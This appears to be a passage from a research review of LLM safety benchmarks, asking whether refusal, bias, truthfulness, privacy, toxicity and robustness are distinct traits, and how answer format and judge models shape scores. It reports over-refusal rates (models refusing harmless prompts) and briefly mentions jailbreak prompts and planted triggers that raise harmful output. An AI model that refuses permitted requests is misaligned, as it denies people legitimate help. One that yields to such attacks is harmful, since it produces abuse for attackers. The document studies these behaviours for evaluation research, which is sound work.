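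Evidence from outside safety supports the same separation. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts were written by AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to change, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity (d′) shifted in three. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. However, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions and found that raising the temperature, which makes output more random, changed both sensitivity and criterion.

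An operator's instructions can easily change how strictly a model refuses, so strictness is only partly a stable trait of the model. A benchmark run without a system prompt measures it under one condition.

### Differences between model families

Models differ widely in how they balance the two errors, even without a change of prompt. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups) and BOLD (harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

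The table shows results for four of the models tested on OR-Bench. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formulas, with every safe reply to a toxic prompt counted as a refusal.

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Unsafe replies to toxic prompts | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
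| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Llama and DeepSeek differ mainly in their criterion. Qwen makes few errors of either kind, so a cautious threshold is not the only route to a good safety score. Airavata, a model for Indian languages, refuses far more harmless prompts than Llama and still gives unsafe replies much more often. (The highest d′ is imprecise, because 0.16% of OR-Bench's 655 toxic prompts is a single reply.)

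Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that over-refusal and harmful compliance are effectively independent, since their correlation across models is −0.03. But that correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the rates in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about −0.38, with an interval from roughly −0.70 to 0.06, which is compatible with anything from a strong trade-off to none.

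Two features of the study would also weaken any measured trade-off. A model can respond to a toxic prompt safely without refusing, for example by correcting its premise, so a model that refuses less doesn't necessarily comply harmfully more. The measure of harmful compliance is noisy, since the rates from two judge models correlated at only 0.36. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong correlation between two refusal rates.

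The paper also reports that refusal and compliance are stable within model families across sizes and generations. This is convincing for Qwen, whose five models refused between 0.2% and 2.9% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, but less so for Llama, whose rates ranged from 0.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 11.1% for Llama 3 8B. The differences between families were also not statistically significant in the paper's own test (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

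Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences between families to post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse. Stability within a family cannot establish this, because models in one family usually share an architecture too. A better comparison is between Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, which DeepSeek built by further training a Qwen model of that size. Both refused less than 0.2% of the harmless prompts, but Qwen gave unsafe replies to 0% of the toxic prompts and DeepSeek-R1 to 15.7%. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's results, Llama 3.3 70B had a d′ of 2.29 and DeepSeek's version of a 70B Llama had 0.98. Both comparisons support the post-training explanation and suggest that post-training can change sensitivity as well as the criterion.

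### One threshold per model is a simplification

A model's readiness to refuse can also depend on which group a prompt mentions. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Protection against harmful prompts can vary by group too. Airavata gave unsafe replies to 9.0% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 2.6% of those about Asian people.

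Al Hasan and Biswas conclude from such figures that models protect racial and religious groups well but consistently fail to protect disabled people. Their data support the claim that particular models treat groups unequally, but not that general pattern. Airavata is the only model whose rate of unsafe replies clearly peaks for mental disability. The other models in their table average 0.36% for mental disability and 0.47% for women. DeepSeek-R1 7B did better on both disability categories than on any other group, and worst on prompts about Jewish people.

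Refusals can also depend on how a prompt is worded. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts arranged in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of them. But an index of severe inconsistency, which compares each refused prompt with the most similar accepted ones, flagged 41% of Mistral's refusals and only 0.4% of Qwen's. The index uses each model's own internal representation of words, so it allows only loose comparisons between models. Still, the contrast suggests that two models can refuse equally often but differ greatly in how consistently they treat similar prompts.

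### Refusal inside the model

Research on the internal workings of language models may explain why readiness to refuse behaves like one dimension. While a model processes a prompt, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends on one direction in each model they studied. Strengthening it made the models refuse even harmless instructions. If one direction has this much influence, training could easily shift refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

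*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of unclear requests. Each type had its own direction in the models' activity, but changing the activity along any of these directions produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Distinct internal causes can therefore appear as one factor in benchmark scores.

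Models also appear to represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified a harmfulness direction in addition to the refusal direction. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's classification of harm. In a post with the same title, they add that a model may internally classify an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

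The distinction between recognising harm and being ready to refuse resembles the one between evidence and threshold in signal detection theory, though so far this is only an analogy. A model may have a high false-alarm rate (F), meaning it often refuses harmless requests, because it recognises harm poorly or because it tends to refuse even when it recognises harm well. Benchmark replies alone cannot distinguish these causes, so a low d′, which means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests poorly, does not prove that the model fails to recognise harm.

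Internal measurements can have the same ambiguity. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a score from how differently a model responds internally to safe and unsafe prompts. Across 18 variants of three models, the score correlated at 0.93 with avoiding harmful compliance. This supports a link between internal state and behaviour, but the team does not assume that the score separates refusal from recognition of harm, so the correlation cannot show which of these is responsible.

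### What refusal can and cannot explain

Readiness to refuse is the best available explanation for most of the agreement among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, because models that score better on these benchmarks tend to do worse on tests of over-refusal. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* finds the same inverse relation with a different panel. The explanation works less well for AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and the HarmBench copyright items, which Stewart and colleagues found to be partly separate.

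A high harm score can reflect better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests as well as strictness. The ten models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on the full set of requests differed widely in discrimination, with d′ values from 0.98 to 3.02. Reporting refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts side by side would let readers see whether a model's score reflects better discrimination or a lower threshold for refusing.

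The truthfulness factor, by contrast, is almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refuse readily could have scored higher on TruthfulQA, because it counts "no comment" as truthful. This suggests that models that are strict about harmful requests are not especially likely to decline ordinary questions that invite misconceptions.

Refusal also explains little of a model's accuracy on BBQ. "Unknown" is the right answer to only half of BBQ's questions, so a model that tends to choose it gains accuracy on that half and loses accuracy on the other. This fits the near-zero correlation between BBQ and safety in BenchMIRT.

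Readiness to refuse can distort scores more on bias tests that count a refusal as a safe reply. A model that refused every ToxiGen prompt about a minority would produce no toxic statements about it and would get a perfect harmful compliance rate of zero. It would also be useless to members of that minority who wanted to discuss their own religion or heritage, and the rate doesn't measure this unequal treatment.

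## Do bias, truthfulness, privacy and the other named dimensions hold up as distinct traits?

Most of the named dimensions do not hold up as distinct traits on current evidence. Refusal and over-refusal are the most clearly separate from the rest, though they may be largely two ends of one trait. Bias benchmarks give inconsistent results, truthfulness scores depend on whether models choose an answer or write one, and there are too few usable tests of toxicity and privacy to judge either.

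*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provides the broadest evidence. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity, using 53 models from 31 families. The ideal design, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, measures every trait by every method. Existing benchmarks don't cover every combination, so the team compared groups of benchmarks intended to measure similar things.

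They grouped the benchmarks by taking each one's stated purpose from the paper that introduced it and giving similar purposes a shared label. For example, they put a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" under "safety detection".

The team dropped four benchmarks as saturated because the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the score range. They dropped another four because the rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. That left 48 scores, of which 17 measure capability (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 31 measure safety:

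| Safety label | Scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, the harmful prompts in XSTest |
| Bias | 8 | BBQ accuracy, BBQ bias score, DecodingTrust fairness |
| Over-refusal | 3 | the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and XSTest |
| Safety detection | 3 | labelling text as unsafe or toxic |
| Unsafe behaviour | 3 | WMDP, sycophancy |
| Ethics | 2 | ETHICS, MoralChoice |
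| Privacy | 2 | ConfAIde, PersonalInfoLeak |

Toxicity, truthfulness and robustness have no label of their own here, so this study can say little about them directly.

### Two tests of a label

For the first test, Desai and colleagues correlated the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks, then averaged the correlations within each label and between labels. If a label names a distinct trait, its benchmarks should correlate strongly with one another and less strongly with benchmarks under other labels.

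The second test uses individual items from the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted the Rasch model twice. The first version gives every language model one ability θ that covers both benchmarks, and the second gives it a separate ability for each. Both versions then predict a held-out fifth of the responses.

The measure of success is the AUC, the share of cases in which a passed item gets a higher predicted probability than a failed one. The result for a pair is

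ΔAUC = AUC with two abilities − AUC with one shared ability.

A value near zero means one ability predicts the responses about as well as two. A value of 0.01 means adding the second ability puts one more case in a hundred in the right order.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
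| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Unsafe behaviour and any capability | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Capability benchmarks with the same label correlate with each other, but the labels do not mark distinct traits. Outside summarisation, benchmarks with different labels correlate as strongly, on average, as benchmarks with the same label. A model's rank in reasoning is therefore a good guide to its rank in knowledge, and labelling the two separately adds little information.

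Safety benchmarks have the opposite problem. Their average correlation within a label is 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks, and the correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias are often near zero or negative. The refusal correlations may be low partly because the benchmarks are themselves mixtures, since Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench alone splits by type of item. But refusal is not the worst case, because its ΔAUC of 0.021 is below the average for safety labels, as is the 0.010 for over-refusal. Some other safety labels must therefore be well above that average.

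Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlate slightly more closely with capability than with one another. In a robustness check comparing the four labels' correlations with capability and with other safety labels, the average difference is only 0.04, ignoring signs. The item-level result for ethics is more striking, because a single ability fits an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark as well as it fits two capability benchmarks.

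Privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores fall as capability rises, partly because of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which wrong answers count as safer. But a model can score well on WMDP without lacking that knowledge, because Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal needed separate abilities more than any other pair of labels did, with a ΔAUC of 0.062. Their average correlation is −0.42 when both are scored so that higher means better behaviour.

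The high ΔAUC does not by itself show two traits. In the Rasch model, a higher θ makes a pass more likely on every item. A strict model passes the refusal items and fails the over-refusal items, and no single θ can produce that pattern. The shared-ability version would therefore fit badly even if strictness alone explained the results. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores before fitting to avoid this problem, but they describe no such step for over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose method allows negative loadings, put both kinds of test on one factor.

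The correlation is better evidence that the two are partly distinct. If the benchmarks measured only strictness, and measured it well, the correlation would be close to −1. It is −0.42, so the two rankings share 18% of their variance. Noise and disagreement among the refusal benchmarks must explain some of the gap, but some probably reflects real differences in how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

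### What weak agreement means

Desai and colleagues do not treat weak correlations as proof of bad tests, because many safety concepts may have several aspects that need not vary together, and what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting. This is a fair defence of the individual benchmarks, but it does not show that each label names a single trait. If two good bias tests rank models differently because they cover different aspects of bias, then "bias" names a topic, and a model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on the other.

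The team did not remove general ability before comparing labels, so a broad capability dimension could be raising many of the correlations. The two tests also give conflicting results for some pairs of benchmarks. CALM, a bias benchmark, correlates at 0.57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, yet their ΔAUC is 0.063, about as high as the average for refusal and over-refusal. Similar rankings are therefore not enough to show that two benchmarks measure the same thing.

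### Bias: what BBQ accuracy measures

BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a commercial model release, as it was for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Four studies suggest that BBQ accuracy mostly measures reasoning.

Parrish and colleagues wrote an ambiguous and a disambiguated version of every BBQ template. Desai and colleagues give an ambiguous example in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable". A disambiguated version would add the missing information, making one of the two people the correct answer.

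Accuracy means something different in the ambiguous and disambiguated halves of BBQ. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a study of a Filipino version, explains that a wrong answer to an ambiguous question always names a social group without evidence. On disambiguated questions, high accuracy mainly indicates good comprehension, and low accuracy does not show whether the errors followed a stereotype.

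Parrish and colleagues therefore defined a bias score as well. For disambiguated questions it is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a group) − 1,

which is 1 if every such answer fits the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. For ambiguous questions, the same quantity is multiplied by (1 − accuracy), so that a model that rarely names a group gets a score near zero.

Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 ambiguous questions. Model A answers "unknown" 900 times and gives the stereotyped answer 100 times. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its bias score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Model B answers "unknown" 600 times, gives the stereotyped answer 200 times and names the other group 200 times. Its accuracy is 0.6 and its bias score is 0.4 × 0 = 0. Model B has the better bias score despite its lower accuracy and twice as many stereotyped answers. The two scores measure different things, and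 neither is enough alone.

The four studies used different panels and methods:

| Study | Models | BBQ result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | loads on a reasoning factor at 1.01 |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | disambiguated half correlates with capability at 0.77 |
| Ai2 | 100 | correlates with reasoning at 0.85 and with safety at 0.06, after reversing the safety axis |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | accuracy fits the reasoning label better than the bias label |

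The last result comes from a relabelling test, in which Desai and colleagues took the average correlation between BBQ accuracy and the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. A positive difference favours relabelling BBQ as a capability benchmark. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. It was 0.12 among models released before October 2024 and 0.18 among later ones, so older, weaker models do not explain it. The same test favoured keeping OR-Bench's existing label, so it does not favour relabelling every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark.

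However, the relabelling test is easier to pass than it looks. Bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another, so almost any coherent group of benchmarks could match BBQ better than the other bias benchmarks do. Ai2's correlation of 0.85 is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what those other benchmarks measure.

It is less clear whether both halves of BBQ track reasoning. In their 2024 panel, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.37 between capability and the score for the ambiguous half, meaning that more capable models tended to do somewhat worse on it. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over the two halves, so their test cannot show whether the halves differ. They argue that even ambiguous items require reasoning, since a model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it failed to notice that the passage doesn't contain the answer. That is plausible,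 but separate results for the ambiguous half in a recent panel would be better evidence.

Ren and colleagues considered the disambiguated half of BBQ the more serious problem in practice. Parrish and colleagues had included it as a comparison for the ambiguous half, but Google DeepMind cited improved performance on it as a safety result.

### A fairness score that penalises knowledge

The fairness test in DecodingTrust also fits another label better than its own, for a different reason. The model uses a description of a person, including race, gender, age and education, to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The score is the demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a high income. A smaller gap counts as fairer.

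Suppose that 30% of the men and 10% of the women in a test set really earn that much. A model that predicts every income correctly has a gap of 0.20. A model that answers "no" for everyone has a gap of zero and a perfect fairness score. Knowledge of how income relates to the other attributes can therefore make the score worse. (If the test set had equal shares of high earners in both groups, a perfect predictor would also have no gap. Wang and colleagues included test groups with different gaps in these shares.)

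The results fit this account. In the relabelling test, DecodingTrust fairness was closer to knowledge than to bias by 0.14 (interval 0.05 to 0.24), and its correlation with knowledge was negative. A low DecodingTrust fairness score is weak evidence that a model is prejudiced, because a well-informed model could get the same score. It can still be reasonable to demand an equal rate of favourable predictions from a lender or employer.

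### Bias metrics disagree with one another

Desai and colleagues found that correlations between bias scores for different demographic groups on the same benchmark were 0.72 higher than those for the same group on different benchmarks. If gender bias and racial bias were traits of a model, its gender scores on two benchmarks should instead agree better than its gender and race scores on one benchmark. The scores evidently depend far more on the design of the test than on the group it is about.

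*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) supports this with a more controlled design. It puts nine bias benchmarks into a common framework and varies how the questions are asked. Models that looked almost free of bias in one question design showed severe stereotyped preferences when they had to compare groups. Reasoning step by step before answering had little effect in the first design and strengthened the bias in the comparison design. This result is also a good reason not to take BBQ's link with reasoning as a sign that better reasoning removes bias.

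The relation between bias and general quality depends on the kind of bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers 24 reward models, which score other models' replies during training. Their rank on a standard benchmark was related to bias about race and religion, but not clearly to bias about gender and profession. The relation for race and religion disappeared among models of the same family, so it probably reflects differences between developers' base models.

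Different formulas can also give conflicting results for the same behaviour. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.6 between two metrics of how unequally a model performs across groups, the difference in F1 scores and EOD (which compares error rates). Models that looked more biased on one metric tended to look less biased on the other.

The problem existed before chatbots, in systems that represented each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers measured bias in these systems in two ways. Intrinsic metrics measure stereotyped associations in the embeddings themselves. Extrinsic metrics measure unequal performance in an application that uses the embeddings, such as a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to.

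The usual intrinsic metric is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For gender and careers, it first calculates for each word w

s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words.

It then subtracts the average s for family words from the average s for career words and divides by the standard deviation. A large positive value means career words are closer to male words than family words are.

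Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in applications. They trained embeddings, measured WEAT, built an application with them and measured the gap in precision or recall between groups. Then they made the embeddings more or less biased and repeated both measurements. They did this for hundreds of trained models, with two embedding methods, two tasks (pronoun resolution and hate speech detection) and two languages. WEAT had a moderately high correlation with the application gap in a handful of conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative.

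Later studies suggest that part of this disagreement came from mismatched tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the extrinsic tests, so both metrics covered the same bias. WEAT then predicted bias in pronoun resolution, but still not in hate speech detection. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the pronoun system's F1 scores differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and other cases.

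*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that such agreement can depend on the dataset. An intrinsic metric correlated strongly with extrinsic metrics when it was measured on the same dataset as them, but had no correlation with them (r² = 0.025) when it was measured on another. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several intrinsic metrics with bias in an occupation classifier, using five language models. One variant of WEAT agreed strongly with the classifier's bias, while CrowS-Pairs, a widely used set of stereotype sentences, agreed less.

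These older systems differ a lot from current models, so their exact correlations no longer matter much, but the pattern has persisted. Bias metrics tend to agree when they share data or design, and often don't when all they have in common is the name. Convergent validity requires the opposite, that measures of the same trait agree even when their data and design differ.

### Truthfulness: choosing an answer or writing one

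Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlate with capability in both the base models (a correlation of 0.70) and the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested. Burnell and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA and BBQ load on reasoning because a model must work out the answer in the moment and resist a misleading association. Desai and colleagues, who also used the multiple-choice version, followed HELM in labelling it a knowledge test, although another study classifies TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark.

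Truthfulness looks more like a separate dimension when models write their own answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found their truthfulness factor with this version of the test, which they scored using BLEURT-20, a program that rates how similar a reply is to reference answers.

This scoring is noisy. When the team collected replies from the same services again, the typical service got a different mark on 25% of the TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. Random noise of this size matters less for the total score. If two runs disagree on 25% of items, the variance per item is about half of that, 0.125, and the standard error of the average over 817 items is

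√(0.125 / 817) = 0.012,

or about 1.2 percentage points. The noise could blur the order of models with similar scores, but it is unlikely to create a factor. A consistent preference for certain styles of answer is a bigger worry, because averaging would not remove it.

The truthfulness factor's main weakness is that it rests on a single truthfulness test, TruthfulQA. The factor's other test, Do-Not-Answer, measures refusal, and the two share only about 27% of their variance. A second test with written answers to factual questions should correlate more strongly with TruthfulQA than Do-Not-Answer does. Until someone adds such a test to a broad suite, "truthfulness" is only a reasonable guess at what the factor measures.

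### Toxicity and privacy: too few tests

The usual toxicity benchmarks no longer separate models well enough to show whether toxicity is a distinct trait. Desai and colleagues stopped collecting data on RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD, two sets of prompts for measuring harmful text, because scores were saturated. ToxiGen has much the same problem in Ai2's panel.

Civil Comments still separates models, but it tests whether they can recognise toxic comments, which may be why it loaded on the reasoning factor found by Burnell and colleagues. A model could do very well on this task and still write abuse on request.

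Harder prompts can bring back some variation. Wang and colleagues found that the probability of toxic output from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed below 32% with ordinary prompts but rose to almost 100% with adversarial ones. GPT-4 was more toxic under the adversarial prompts because it was more likely to follow them. A toxicity score from such a test would partly measure how readily a model follows bad instructions, so it would not isolate toxicity either.

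There is even less evidence on privacy. Desai and colleagues' analysis has two benchmarks labeled privacy, so their convergence is measured by a single correlation. Only one of the two has pass-or-fail items, so there is no ΔAUC within privacy.

The two benchmarks also test very different things. ConfAIde measures how closely a model's ratings of sensitive information match people's ratings, which takes judgement. PersonalInfoLeak measures how often a model produces a real person's email address, which depends on what the model memorised or can guess. A more capable model might well do better on ConfAIde and worse on PersonalInfoLeak. DecodingTrust adds a third kind of test, in which a user reveals personal details during a conversation and the model should not repeat them. There is little reason to expect scores on these three tests to rise and fall together, and no one has checked whether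 they do across a large panel of models.

### Robustness is several things

Robustness means a model keeps behaving well when its input changes, but measured robustness depends heavily on the kind of change. Ren and colleagues found that scores on fixed sets of tricky questions rise with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks does not. A single robustness trait could not easily explain both results.

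Wang and colleagues found the same kind of split within one suite, DecodingTrust, when they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate on AdvGLUE's altered sentences and on unusual writing styles, and was less easily misled by prompt examples that contained an accidental pattern, such as a word that happened to go with one answer. But it was more vulnerable to examples with a planted trigger, which teach a model to give a wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. DecodingTrust puts both kinds of misleading example under "robustness to adversarial demonstrations", so which model does better varies even within one named perspective.

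Two models are too few to estimate a correlation, and both are from 2023. Still, a sensible explanation for the reversal is that a model that learns more from its prompt will also learn more from a malicious one. Close attention to the prompt raises scores on some robustness tests and lowers them on others, so a combined score could stay the same while a model became safer against one kind of change and less safe against another.

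## How much of the structure comes from answer format and automated judges?

Answer format accounts for some of the structure, and automated judges may account for more, but no study has separated the effect of how a benchmark is scored from the effect of what it measures. Two benchmarks can correlate because they measure the same trait, because both are multiple-choice, or because the same judge marks both. Psychologists use the term "method variance" for the part of a score that comes from format or marking.

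### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect method variance. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. In an invented example, the traits are privacy and truthfulness, and each has a multiple-choice test and a written-answer test marked by a language model.

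| | Privacy, choice | Truthfulness, choice | Privacy, judged | Truthfulness, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, choice | (0.8) | | | |
| Truthfulness, choice | 0.5 | (0.8) | | |
| Privacy, judged | 0.4 | 0.1 | (0.8) | |
| Truthfulness, judged | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | (0.8) |

The diagonal holds each test's reliability, such as its internal consistency, in place of the usual 1, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains.

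The two privacy tests use different methods and correlate at 0.4, which is some evidence that they measure the same trait. The two multiple-choice tests correlate more strongly, at 0.5, even though one is about privacy and the other about truthfulness. Method variance produces this pattern because sharing a method raises the correlation between tests, even when they measure different traits.

In the example, the trait accounts for 40% of the variance in each score, the method for another 40%, and noise for the remaining 20%. The two traits correlate at 0.25. Tests of the same trait by different methods therefore correlate at 0.4. Tests of different traits correlate at 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 if they use different methods, and at 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 if they use the same method.

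A principal component analysis of this matrix gives eigenvalues of 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The second component contrasts the multiple-choice tests with the judged ones, and only the third contrasts privacy with truthfulness, so an analyst who kept two components would have missed the difference between the traits.

Researchers can't detect this problem if they measure each trait with only one method. A suite with only the multiple-choice privacy test and the judged truthfulness test would give a single correlation of 0.1, which would look like good evidence that privacy and truthfulness are distinct traits.

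### Format against concept

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* looks for method variance in existing benchmarks. In the bias results, for example, scores depended more on a test's design than on the demographic group.

To see whether answer format matters too, Desai and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal by how similarly they rank models. One refusal test, from the SG-Bench suite, is multiple-choice. It clustered with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal tests that use written replies, and it correlated at 0.50 with questions from a law school admission exam.

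The team measured the two influences together with a partial Mantel test, which treats each pair of benchmarks as one observation and predicts the pair's correlation from whether the two share a concept and whether they share a format. Because each benchmark appears in many pairs, the pairs are not independent, so the team assessed significance by repeatedly shuffling the benchmarks and refitting.

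| How the team coded format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds: multiple choice, exact match, language-model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Two kinds: language-model judge, everything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three kinds of format, shared format and shared concept both significantly predict similarity, and the coefficient for format is twice as large. Shared concept no longer predicts similarity when there are only two kinds. Desai and colleagues conclude that shared use of a language-model judge predicts similarity better than shared concept.

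That conclusion is weaker than the coefficients suggest, because the scores that use a language-model judge are almost the same ones that measure refusal. According to the published lists, nine of the ten refusal scores use such a judge, and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension scores does. Of the 190 pairs these 20 scores form, 155 share both concept and judging or share neither, so they cannot separate the effect of judging from the effect of concept. Of the remaining 35 pairs, 19 involve the one multiple-choice refusal test. The other 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and those two labels don't mark distinct traits. The 0.526 could therefore largely reflect refusal, plus one unusual test.

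Desai and colleagues marked four sets of prompts again with Llama 3.3 70B in place of their default judge, Qwen3-30B. The gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58, so the quirks of one judge are unlikely to explain it. But the second judge was also a language model and marked the same written replies, so the check cannot separate the effect of judging from the effect of refusal.

Answer format may also change which trait is measured. Asking a model to pick the safer of two options tests whether it can recognise safe behaviour, while giving it a harmful request tests how it responds. If the two scores disagree, the cause could be a real difference between recognising safe behaviour and behaving safely, and "method variance" would then be a misleading name for it.

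Some format effects are plain errors, though, as in the four benchmarks that Desai and colleagues dropped over answer format. Their scores for three models that HELM had also tested had an average rank correlation with HELM's of only 0.25 on those four, compared with 0.74 on the ten shared benchmarks they kept. On one of the four, Llama 2 70B gave no scorable answer to any question. On another, bAbI, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two (such as "west north"), and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

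### Errors that shift and errors that reorder

The bAbI error lowered the scores of nearly every model, so it hardly affected their order. The unscorable answers lowered one model's score and left others alone. Only the second kind of error can change a factor structure. Write a model's score on a benchmark as

observed score = true score + b + u,

where b is an error that is the same for every model and u is an error that differs between models. Subtracting the benchmark's mean, the first step in calculating a correlation, removes b completely. If a judge is twice as strict with everyone, dividing by the standard deviation removes that too.

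Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated traits, but the same judge scores both and consistently gives higher scores to models with a certain writing style. If this bias accounts for 20% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, the benchmarks will correlate at 0.2. A factor analysis of several such benchmarks could find a factor that reflects only the judge's bias.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides data on both kinds of error. Six models replied once to each of 400 HarmBench requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every reply under 12 different prompts. The prompts all defined harm in the same way, but they differed in whether they told the judge to assess each claim separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

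Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or persona moved DeepSeek V3's rate by 20.1 points.

The order of the models changed much less. Zhang measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The average τ between prompts was 0.89. With six models, this means that on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs changed order between two prompts.

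The average harmful rate across the six models rises from 5.7% under the most lenient prompt to 17.6% under the strictest. But both prompts rank the models in the same order, and the two sets of rates correlate at 0.94, so a factor analysis would treat them as nearly the same measurement.

Some prompt changes did affect models differently. The prompts that asked for an overall verdict gave higher average harmful rates than the claim-by-claim prompts for five models, but MiniMax M2's average fell from 2.8% to 0.4%. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all six claim-by-claim prompts, while two of the six overall prompts reversed that order and one produced a tie. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 was judging its own replies here, which is a further reason for caution about its position.)

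Copyright requests caused most of the variation between judge prompts. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, and no other category's varied by more than 5.4. They make up a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests, so they could account for about 10 points of the 12-point gap between the most lenient and strictest prompts. Memorisation is still a good explanation for the partly separate copyright factor that Stewart and colleagues found, but part of the separation could come from differences in what judges count as copying.

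### Changing the judge model

Changing the judge seems to alter model rankings more than changing the prompt does. Zhang also divided the 12 prompts among three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5), and the average τ fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. Because the prompts were the same 12 as before, the drop most likely comes from the judges. Six models are too few to estimate the size of the drop well.

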